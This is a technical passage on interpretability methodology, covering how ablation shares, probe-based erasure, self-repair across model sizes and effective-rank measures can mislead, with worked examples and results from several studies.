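The choice of partner prompt matters as much as the method, because a head's share depends on whether the partner prompt removes the information the head handles. In the name task, the partner prompt can either swap the two names or use three different names. With three different names, four heads that help to detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26, one of them second. All four drop out of the top 26 when the names are swapped, because a name still repeats.

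Ablating a node (a whole component) changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when circuits made of edges were scored, keeping every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Scores for networks of different sizes are therefore not comparable unless they use the same method.

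A statement about "the fraction of the model" means little without the unit being counted. Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller when they counted neurons inside the MLPs rather than coordinates of the MLPs' outputs. With their best method for ranking neurons, about 200 neurons, or less than 0.05% of those in the model's MLPs, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

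**The behavioural score.** The share depends on which score is used to measure the behaviour. Suppose an ablation reduces the difference in logits between two possible answers from 4 to 2. Measured in logits, the share is 50%. Measured by probability, it is 21%, because the probability of the right answer falls only from 98% to 88%, which is 21% of its original distance from chance. Measured by accuracy, it is 0% if the model still picks the right answer every time. As with steering effects, logits are the better choice for comparing sizes.

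### One or two neurons and a true/false verdict

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, report large shares for very few neurons. They asked four chat-tuned models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single fact. The score is the model's preference for the right verdict in logits, summed over the true statement and its false partner. They then gave the chosen neurons the values those neurons had on the partner statement:

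| Model | Neurons | Intact score | After the swap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

The ablated components carry almost the same share of the behaviour in both models, although ablation lowers the score by 10.3 in Qwen and 4.1 in Llama. The raw drops differ because Qwen's intact score is more than twice Llama's.

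These shares depend on how far the experimenter moved the neurons. Ahmad and colleagues put every possible replacement value $v$ on one axis, which they call the dose. It is unrelated to the relative dose of a steering vector. If a neuron has the value $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on its partner, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its own value. At $\lambda = 0$ it is set to the midpoint $m$, where it no longer distinguishes true from false. At $\lambda = -1$ it takes its partner's value, which signals the opposite verdict. The shares in the table all use $\lambda = -1$, so they measure the effect of reversing the neuron's signal rather than removing it.

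Going from 1 to 0 is half the change from 1 to −1, so if the score responds linearly, removing the signal in Llama lowers the score by half of 4.11, or about 2.06. This is 26% of 7.78. The corresponding shares for the other models are 27% to 28%.

The formula with $Y_0$ gives the same number without assuming linearity. Swapping every activation in the model would produce the partner's answer, so the score would go from 7.78 to −7.78. A full swap therefore lowers the score by 15.56, and the neuron accounts for 4.11 of that, again 26%. On the scale used for the published shares, a full swap would count as 200%. One neuron carrying about a quarter of a verdict is still remarkable, but "more than half" is misleading.

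The 26% for removal is an estimate. Ahmad and colleagues tested linearity for individual units later in the network and found that straight lines predicted most of the variation at intermediate doses, but that test did not cover the verdict as a whole. When they pushed Llama's neuron beyond its partner's value in equal steps, the score fell by 4.1, 5.1, 5.4 and 5.5, counting the original swap as the first step. The response is slightly nonlinear, so the share at the midpoint may be a little below 26%. The second step reversed the verdict and brought the share to about 118%.

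The dose axis also shows why zero ablation is risky. If a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to 0 is a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past a full reversal, but a dose of +2 on the false one, which strengthens the signal. With Llama's slope, and if the response stayed linear that far, the share would be 79% on true statements and −26% on false ones. The average would match the midpoint's 26% only if the test contained equal numbers of both. Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem. Its dose averages 0 on a balanced set, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 for individual pairs.

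Zero ablation could therefore perturb models of different sizes by different amounts. Setting the components to the midpoint of each pair avoids this.

### A fixed number of components is a smaller part of a larger model

Of our two invented models, the small one has 16 heads per layer (384 in total) and the large one has 64 (5,120 in total). Ablating 12 heads removes 3.1% of the small model's heads but 0.2% of the large model's.

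Whether this matters depends on how the behaviour scales. Suppose first that it is spread evenly over one sixteenth of the heads in each model, or 24 and 320 heads. Now suppose instead that it always takes 24 heads, whatever the size of the model. The shares, assuming that effects add, are:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth of heads, ablate the top 12 | 50% | 4% |
| One sixteenth of heads, ablate the top 3.1% | 50% | 50% |
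| Always 24 heads, ablate the top 12 | 50% | 50% |
| Always 24 heads, ablate the top 3.1% | 50% | 100% |

A single comparison at a fixed number or a fixed fraction can't distinguish these cases from a real change in how much the model relies on its top heads. Plotting the share against the fraction removed, from very few components to all of them, and marking the number of components on the same curve solves this problem. If the curves for models of different sizes coincide by fraction, the behaviour takes up a constant fraction of the model, whereas if they coincide by number, it uses a constant number of components.

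The curve for removing components can look very different from the curve for keeping them. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models, from GPT-2 to models of about 4 billion parameters, represent whether something is alive. Ablating the 20 most important edges left less than 10% of the effect in every model, even though the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour alone were often large. Ablating only 20 edges would therefore give a share above 90% for all four models, without showing which model relied on those edges most.

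Comparing circuit sizes at a single faithfulness target can also mislead, because the result can depend on the target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. The two needed circuits of the same size to reach 85% faithfulness, but the ordinary model needed a much larger one at higher targets. Yet the ordinary model's faithfulness curve was higher on average, with an area under it of 0.87, against 0.60 for the other model.

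### Summarising a curve by its area

MIB reduces each faithfulness curve to two areas. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model's edges, they are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the intact model, so 0 is best. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten fractions from 0.1% to 100% and join the points with straight lines.

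Here is a shorter example with five points:

| Fraction of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, model A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, model B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

For model A, the four strips under the curve have areas of 0.03, 0.07, 0.27 and 0.50, so CPR is 0.87. The curve never rises above 1, so CMD is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13. For model B, the strips add up to 0.99, and joining the distances from 1 in the same way gives a CMD of 0.33. Model B's middle-sized circuits outperform the intact model, which gives it a better CPR than model A but a worse CMD, since lower CMD is better.

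Both areas give little weight to small circuits, because the top half of the axis, where almost any circuit works, counts for half of the total. Suppose a behaviour needs 24 heads in both invented models, and faithfulness rises steadily to 1 as the experimenter includes them. The area is 0.969 in the small model and 0.998 in the large one, even though the circuit makes up 13 times as large a fraction of the small model.

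*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore caps each score at 1 and averages the scores over a logarithmic axis, where going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. In one of the paper's examples, a curve that rose late and overshot had a CPR of 1.01, against 0.94 for one that rose early. The late curve also scored slightly better on CMD, but the early one had the higher logarithmic average, 0.76 to 0.59.

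On a logarithmic axis, the curves for all models need to start at the same fraction of heads. One head is 0.26% of the heads in the small invented model but 0.02% of those in the large one, so starting each curve at one head would give the large model a longer axis. I would start both curves at 0.26%, which is 13 heads in the large model, and show the range below that separately.

### How the ranking affects the share

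Every such curve depends on the order in which the experimenter ablates the components. Ranking the components exactly requires testing each one individually, which is slow in large models, so researchers often use faster gradient-based approximations. In *Slaying the Hydra*, exact ranking of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B took 97 minutes for the slowest task, compared with seconds to minutes in the smaller models.

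Switching from exact ranking to a gradient method can lower the measured share. Over 15 combinations of model and task, the average share on the logarithmic axis was 0.64 with exact ranking and 0.56 and 0.51 with two gradient methods. If researchers ranked heads exactly in small models and by gradients in large ones, they could mistake the effect of the weaker ranking for a behaviour that is more spread out in large models. They should rank components with the same method at every model size and, as when choosing a layer, use different prompts for ranking than for measuring the share.

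Components may also carry a high share of a behaviour because the model needs them for everything. *Slaying the Hydra* corrects for this by subtracting the average share of other tasks that the same components carry. After this correction, one gradient method that had matched the best method on four of five tasks in a Qwen3 model scored below zero on three of them. When the behaviour is honesty, the other tasks could include grammar, arithmetic and recall of facts.

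### Evidence across model sizes

Of these studies, only Bayat Makou and colleagues score circuits in more than two sizes of one model family. In five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text. They also ran a smaller study on verb agreement. Circuits from repeated runs contained different edges but did the same job. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core common to most types of input recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance on the copying task. These results are a good reason to compare circuits across sizes by their performance rather than their components, although copying is a very different behaviour from deception.

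The true/false verdict is the closest of these behaviours to a safety property. Ahmad and colleagues measured it in only one model size from each of four families, so the similar shares they found can't show whether the share changes with size. Repeating the experiment on the six Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters would be a natural next step. Ahmad and colleagues keep only statements that a model judges correctly, so each size would be tested on a different set. Using only the statements that all six models judge correctly would fix this, but it would limit the result to facts that the smallest model gets right.

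## Checking what an ablation removed

A low mediated share may mean that the model does not depend on the information the ablated components carry. It may also mean that the ablation left that information elsewhere in the same layer, or that other components made up for the loss. The last two effects can vary with model size, so either could create a trend in shares even if larger models rely on the ablated components as much as smaller ones do.

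### A refitted probe recovers its accuracy

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers often train a probe, delete the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs, and measure how much performance drops. They usually take a large drop as evidence that the model uses the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property from the layer.

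In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations. Jiang trained four-layer models of width 128, including transformers and Mamba models (which update a running state instead of using attention), on three formal tasks: Parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even), bracket depth, and combining a series of permutations. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For a transformer tracking bracket depth, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation, and for a Mamba model on Parity it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

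An example with two coordinates explains why. Let $y$ be 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one, and suppose that the layer stores it twice:

$$h = (y, y)$$

If the probe reads only the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second coordinate. The behaviour collapses, giving a share of 100%, if later layers use the first copy, and stays the same, giving 0%, if they use the second. Neither share shows whether the behaviour depends on $y$, because the layer still contains $y$ in both cases.

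Jiang found both patterns. On bracket depth, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but the refitted probe performed as well as before. On Parity and permutations, accuracy fell by 0 to 4.9% in the main results. An appendix lists losses of 19% and 32% for two Parity models, so the size of these losses is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the refitted probe results.

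Later layers can also rebuild what an ablation deleted. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) deleted the direction that a probe used to recognise memorised text in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The probe's signal fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at the edited layer but had partly recovered two layers later, and the model still reproduced the text. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested a model that runs the same layers several times. Deleting one concept direction during the second pass preserved all 42 of the model's correct answers, while deleting ten preserved only 6.

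### Removing every direction a probe can find

If one direction is not enough, the experimenter can keep going. Iterative nullspace projection does this as follows:

1. Train a linear probe $w$, scaled to length 1, to read the property from a layer's activations.
2. Delete its direction from every activation, $h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too.
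4. Repeat until no new probe beats chance, or until a fixed budget of directions runs out.
5. Run the model with all these directions deleted at that layer, and measure the loss in performance.
6. Do the same with random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions.

Jiang expresses the loss as (intact − ablated) / (intact − chance), a mediated share that uses chance accuracy as the fully ablated score. For a model that starts at 98% accuracy on a yes/no task, a loss of 0.71 means accuracy falls to about 64%.

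This test reversed the conclusion for Parity and permutations. In nine of the ten combinations of small model and task, deleting the full subspace cost between 0.78 and 0.98, while random subspaces of the same dimension cost at most 0.039. Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models of width 768 and allowed up to 256 deletions:

| Task | Model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Loss | Loss with random subspace |
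|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia 160M | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba 130M | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia 160M | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba 130M | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

Chance accuracy is 0.50 for Parity and 0.09 for bracket depth, so much of the bracket information survived. Only 4 of the 16 training runs reached chance within the budget. This makes it harder to compare models of different sizes, because a fixed number of deletions may leave more of the property in a wider model and make the model look less dependent on it. Comparing models at the same remaining probe accuracy would be better.

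The method can also show that a model does not need a property at a given layer. In one small Mamba model trained on Parity, 23 deletions lowered a fresh probe's score to 0.514, but the model still solved the task.

The evidence comes from small models and formal tasks, which are very different from honesty in a chat model. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity. The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a property stored nonlinearly could remain.

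Iterative projection may also delete more than it needs to. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with mean projection, which deletes the differences between class averages, and LEACE, which makes the smallest change that removes all linear information about the property. In two of three cases, random deletions harmed the main task more than iterative projection did, so the damage from iterative projection could not be attributed to the loss of the property. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE, which gave very similar results.

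Mean projection handles the two-coordinate example in one step. The class averages are $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and deleting the direction between them turns every activation into $(0,0)$. More generally, once two classes have the same average, a linear probe trained with a standard loss can do no better than one that ignores the activations. Removing a yes/no property therefore takes only one deletion at any width, which makes mean projection attractive for comparing model sizes. Estimated averages are never exact, though, so researchers still need to refit a probe on fresh examples.

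### What the random control should match

Deleting many directions can damage a model whatever those directions contain, so each erasure needs a control that deletes random directions. Using the same number of directions in the control works within one model, but the control gets weaker as width increases. Deleting $k$ random directions out of $n$ removes, on average, a fraction $k/n$ of the activations' variance, so deleting 32 removes an average of 3.1% in the small invented model and 0.4% in the large one.

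Suppose that the honesty subspace has 32 directions and carries 10% of the variance in both models. There are three ways to match the control:

| Control matched by | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | 32 directions, 3.1% of variance | 32 directions, 0.4% of variance |
| Fraction of the width | 32 directions, 3.1% of variance | 256 directions, 3.1% of variance |
| Variance removed | 32 directions, 10% of variance | 32 directions, 10% of variance |

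Matching by number tests whether the honesty directions matter more than arbitrary ones. But the control removes a smaller share of the variance in the large model, so the gap between honesty and random directions may widen with size even if the effect of deleting the honesty directions does not change. Matching by fraction removes the same share of the variance in both models, but the large model's control has eight times as many directions as its honesty subspace. Matching by variance is the most demanding because it rules out the possibility that deleting any equally prominent directions would do the same damage.

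Even removing the same fraction of directions can do different amounts of damage on different tasks. In the small transformers, deleting nearly 80% of the directions at random reduced performance by 0.59 on bracket depth but by only 0.001 on Parity. It's therefore better to report the honesty loss and the control loss separately than to combine them into a difference or ratio.

Matching by variance is hard with purely random directions. Jiang drew 10,000 of them and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, aiming for within 20%. Ablating these controls reduced performance by at most 0.004. But most probe directions carried tens of times as much variance as a typical random direction. Even if a single direction carried all the variance in a layer, fewer than 1 random direction in 100,000 would have 20 times the average variance. Many of Jiang's controls therefore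 probably had too little variance. Drawing them from the subspace where activations vary most would give a closer match.

A probe's direction can also carry too little variance for deleting it to be a meaningful test. On Parity, the pretrained Mamba model's probe direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%, compared with 89% for deleting the full subspace.

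### Self-repair

A share can also mislead when other components compensate for the ablation, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They ablated one attention layer at a time and measured how much every other layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's top answer.

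After an ablation, a later attention layer often raised the same answer's logit more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model had learned such backups without dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes models to learn them.

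Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads, ordinary training text and several model families. They defined self-repair as the gap between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

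One of the two identified mechanisms is erasure in reverse. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

The other is normalisation. Ablating a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything else. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the amplification is 2%, the logit gains 0.3, which offsets more than half the loss from ablating a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. They conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

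### Compensation with a fixed gain

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is a response the model was already making. They changed the dose $\lambda$ of the one or two neurons behind the true/false verdict, which they call the core (1 is intact, 0 is neutral and −1 is reversed), and measured what later units contributed at each dose. A straight line described most of them:

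$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is unit $r$'s contribution to the correct verdict, $\text{own}_r$ is the part of that contribution that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed gain. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight: it opposes the core's signal in the intact model and opposes it less when the signal weakens.

One neuron in Gemma 2 9B, which promotes the word "wrong", contributed −2.14 in the intact model and +1.09 when the core signalled the opposite verdict. The line through these two points has a gain of −1.61 and a value of −0.52 at the midpoint, where the core's signal is zero. Removing the core's signal therefore weakens the neuron's opposition by about 1.6, even though the neuron responds to the core in the same way.

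Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a reliable gain, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers had selected units whose outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. However, the researchers had replaced the core's signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deleting a head often does.

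The name-completion results in GPT-2 Small can fit this account, although *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the backup heads there as dormant until the main heads fail. Ablating the three main heads lowers the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups already supported the right name before the ablation, which is compatible with a negative gain if $\text{own}_r$ is large enough to keep their overall contribution positive. Their contribution also grew step by step as Gong and colleagues removed more main heads, which looks more like a gradual response than a switch. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test on this task fitted their line, all with negative gains.

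If the gain is fixed, an ablation still correctly measures how much the model loses overall, but it understates the ablated component's direct contribution because the counterweights stop opposing that component once it is removed.

### Does compensation grow with size?

Suppose a group of heads directly supplies 3 of the 5 logits behind honest answers in both invented models, and a fully ablated model scores 0. If the remaining components restore 20% of the loss in the small model and 60% in the large one when these heads are ablated, the measured shares of the logits lost are 48% and 24%. The large model would seem to rely on these heads half as much as the small one, although their direct contribution is the same in both. More redundancy in larger models would therefore bias their measured shares downward.

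Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured compensation in six Pythia models on the name task and found the opposite trend. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name, choosing how many in each model so that the direct loss was about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main compensating heads at their intact values:

| Pythia model | Direct loss | Loss in output | Loss with compensating heads frozen |
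|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss and scored slightly higher than before. In the two largest, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. The change looks more like a step between 1.4B and 2.8B than a steady trend. With one training run per size, it is hard to say how much of the change is due to size.

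Part of the explanation fits the fixed-gain account. Some heads lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the score, in the intact 410M model, and 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12B model. When the retrieval heads fail, this suppression weakens, so the small model can recover much more of its score.

Larger models still have backups. Gupta and colleagues found that one head covered 90% of the helpful attention response at 1B parameters, but 34 heads were needed at 12B. They suggest that a response spread over more heads may include opposing changes that partly cancel. Such cancellation could also explain why Vaidyanathan and colleagues found signs of stronger interactions in larger GPT-2 models, while net compensation falls with size in Pythia.

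On this task, mediated shares would be too low mainly in the small models. In a separate comparison, where the ablation caused a direct loss of 0.5 logits in both models, the 410M model's score rose by 0.05 and the 12B model's fell by 0.38. Both intact scores were about 4.3, so the heads directly supplied about 12% of the score in each model, but the measured shares would be −1% and 9%. A researcher could easily conclude from these shares that the larger model relies more on the heads.

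The trend also appeared when Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The fraction of the loss that reached the output rose unevenly from 55% at 410M parameters to 91% at 12B, and it also rose overall in a second model family, OPT. However, these results all come from one simple task. None of these studies measures compensation for honesty or deception across model sizes, so the direction of the bias for those properties is unknown.

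### Checks before reporting a share

The first four checks test whether the information is gone, and the others test for compensation.

1. Make sure that the probe and the ablation use the same activations. In Mamba models, Jiang found that one value the software returns differs from the true residual stream by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.
2. Refit a probe on fresh examples, both at the ablated layer and a few layers later. If it still reads the property, the share describes only the deleted direction.
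3. Delete more directions, or use mean projection, until the refitted probe is close to chance. Aim for the same remaining accuracy in every model.
4. Run random controls matched by number and by variance, and report their losses alongside the main result.
5. Repeat the ablation with the final normalisation factor held at its intact value, and avoid zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most.
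6. Search for backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components. A backup has a much larger effect the second time. On the name task, this ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. On other tasks, Gong and colleagues found only a weak correlation between this ranking and measured repair (about 0.12 on average). The search takes two runs per head, or about 770 for the small invented model and 10,240 for the large one.
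7. Freeze the backups at their intact values and ablate the main components again. The extra loss shows how much the backups had restored. It can be an overestimate, as the 2.8B Pythia model suggests: with its compensating heads frozen, it lost twice as much as the ablated heads had directly supplied.
8. Report the direct loss next to the loss in the output. If only the second changes with model size, the difference lies in how the rest of the network responds.

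## Measuring effective rank without measuring width or sample size

Removing a property from a layer can take one deleted direction or dozens. Effective rank is the usual estimate of how many directions the property occupies. Researchers can compute it without intervening on the model, by recording a set of vectors and measuring how evenly their variation spreads over different directions. But the result depends on the formula, the choice of vectors and the number of samples, and any of these can create a trend with model size.

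### One spectrum, several answers

Take a matrix with one activation per row, subtract the average row, and compute the covariance of every pair of coordinates. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this covariance matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is each direction's share of the total. Ordinary rank counts every eigenvalue above zero, however small, so a little noise pushes it to its maximum. Del Giudice (2020) describes effective dimensionality as the number of equal-variance dimensions that would be equivalent to the actual, unequal ones. Three formulas for it are common:

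$$\text{entropy rank} = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

where $p_1$ is the largest share. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, all three give $k$. Rotating or rescaling all the activations together leaves the shares unchanged, so it doesn't affect any of the three.

The formulas disagree when the spectrum is uneven. Suppose one eigenvalue is 0.5 and fifty others are 0.01 each, which add up to 1:

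- The entropy is $0.5\ln 2 + 50 \times 0.01\ln 100 \approx 2.65$, so the entropy rank is about 14.1.
- The squared shares add up to $0.25 + 50 \times 0.0001 = 0.255$, so the participation ratio is about 3.9.
- The largest share is 0.5, so the stable rank is 2.

As Altaf (2026) explains in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, the participation ratio and stable rank are both exponentials of Rényi entropies. The entropy rank above is another. Higher-order measures give more weight to the strongest directions, and the value never increases with the order. The descending sequence of 14.1, 3.9 and 2 is therefore not specific to this matrix. Many papers instead count the directions needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, which is 46 here for a share of 95%.

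Papers also differ in what they put into the formula. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced the entropy version using singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the spectrum more even, so the same example gives 45 instead of 14.1. Altaf also uses singular values for this measure. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses the name "effective rank" for a participation ratio of the singular-value spectrum, which gives 33 if the singular values are not squared first. A reported effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. The calculations below use eigenvalues.

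### Activations, weights or differences

The choice of matrix matters as much as the formula. The effective rank of a model's activations describes how varied its internal states are across a collection of text, and most of that variety comes from topic, language and grammar. The effective rank of a weight matrix describes a transformation the model can apply, whether or not any prompt uses it. The matrix closest to a safety property contains differences between activations on contrasting prompts, with one row for each pair. For example, a row could be the activation for an honest answer minus the activation for a dishonest answer to the same question. The subtraction cancels much of the content that the two prompts share.

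How many directions these differences occupy depends heavily on the pairs. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used true and false sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, Vicidomini compared the strongest direction of the differences with a probe that could use every coordinate. The AUROCs on held-out pairs were:

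| Statements | One direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs of more obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from two mixed datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more directions when the model doesn't know the facts and when the facts are of different kinds. The evidence for the effect of mixing kinds of facts is much stronger, because the gap between the two columns grows from 0.05 to 0.20 for the mixture but only to 0.06 for obscure facts. If knowledge does matter, truth could appear to take up fewer directions in a larger model on the same prompts, because the larger model knows more facts, even if both models represent known facts in the same way. Using only statements that every model answers correctly would avoid this.

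Small choices in writing the pairs also affect the measured rank. When Vicidomini left out the final full stop, the last token was the answer word itself, and the average gap between one direction and the full probe fell from 0.094 to 0.016 across six models. Truth then looked almost one-dimensional, but Vicidomini attributes this to the identity of the answer word. Negation instead adds a direction. A direction fitted to affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards (AUROC 0.079).

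*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) found some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work only in one or a few. The rank of "honesty" will therefore also tend to rise as researchers add more kinds of dishonesty to the prompts.

### The shared shift and the chat format

Another kind of difference compares a chat-tuned model with its base version on the same prompt. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, collected these differences for 200 harmful requests and counted the directions that hold 95% of their total squared length, averaged over layers:

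| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template for the tuned model only | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Chat template for both models | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Both, after subtracting the average difference | 78 | 76 | 80 |

The first row mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the template. Giving both models the same template reduces the count by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, depending on the family, so a comparison with mismatched formats can rank the families incorrectly. It ranks Llama first, although Llama has the lowest count when the formats match.

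The third row is larger because tuning shifts all the activations in a similar way. Centring (subtracting the average difference) removes this shared shift, which otherwise counts as one very strong direction. Suppose the shift accounts for 90% of the squared length of the differences, and the other 10%, which varies between prompts, spreads evenly over 80 directions. The participation ratio is then 1.2 before centring and 80 after it.

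For honesty, the shared shift is the honesty direction, so centring would discard the main object of interest. It is best to report the share of squared length in the shared shift and the centred rank as two separate results. The centred rank also requires subtracting in the same order for every pair, because reversing some pairs changes the average, although it leaves the uncentred rank unchanged.

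A low count is also not a sign of safety training. Nakamura repeated the measurement on Llama and Gemma with ordinary contrasts, such as English against French and questions against statements, and found about 31 to 37 directions out of roughly 4,000. The counts for harmful requests were lower by a factor of only about 2 to 3.

### How the number of samples limits the rank

Even with the right matrix, a small sample makes the effective rank too low. Consider $n$ activations with $d$ independent coordinates of variance 1. The true participation ratio is $d$, but the estimated covariance matrix gives a different answer:

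1. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is about $d$, so the numerator is about $d^2$.
2. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes about $d$.
3. Away from the diagonal, every true covariance is 0, but its estimate has an average square of about $1/n$, the same chance covariance that inflates similarity scores. There are about $d^2$ such entries, so they add $d^2/n$.
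4. The estimate is therefore

$$\frac{d^2}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{nd}{n+d}$$

With 500 samples, this gives 336 for the small invented model and 471 for the large one, instead of 1,024 and 8,192, so an eightfold difference shrinks to a factor of 1.4. Stable rank would be even further off, at about 173 and 322, under the random-matrix formula that Altaf gives for pure noise, $nd/(\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{d})^2$.

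The same argument for uneven variances gives

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{D}$$

where $D$ is the true participation ratio. The bias depends on how $D$ compares with $n$, so width matters only through $D$. A property with $D = 20$ reads as 19.2 with 500 samples, which is close enough for most purposes, but one with $D = 400$ reads as 222. Keeping the error below 5% takes about 19 samples for each true dimension, or 380 samples when $D$ is 20 and more than 150,000 when it is 8,192.

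The simplest way to test whether the count depends on sample size is to repeat the measurement with fewer prompts. In a middle layer of Llama, Nakamura found 9 directions with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200, so the count had nearly levelled off. Nakamura tested only the uncentred counts this way. The centred counts were 76 to 80 in all three models, and they may be so similar partly because each model had 200 prompts.

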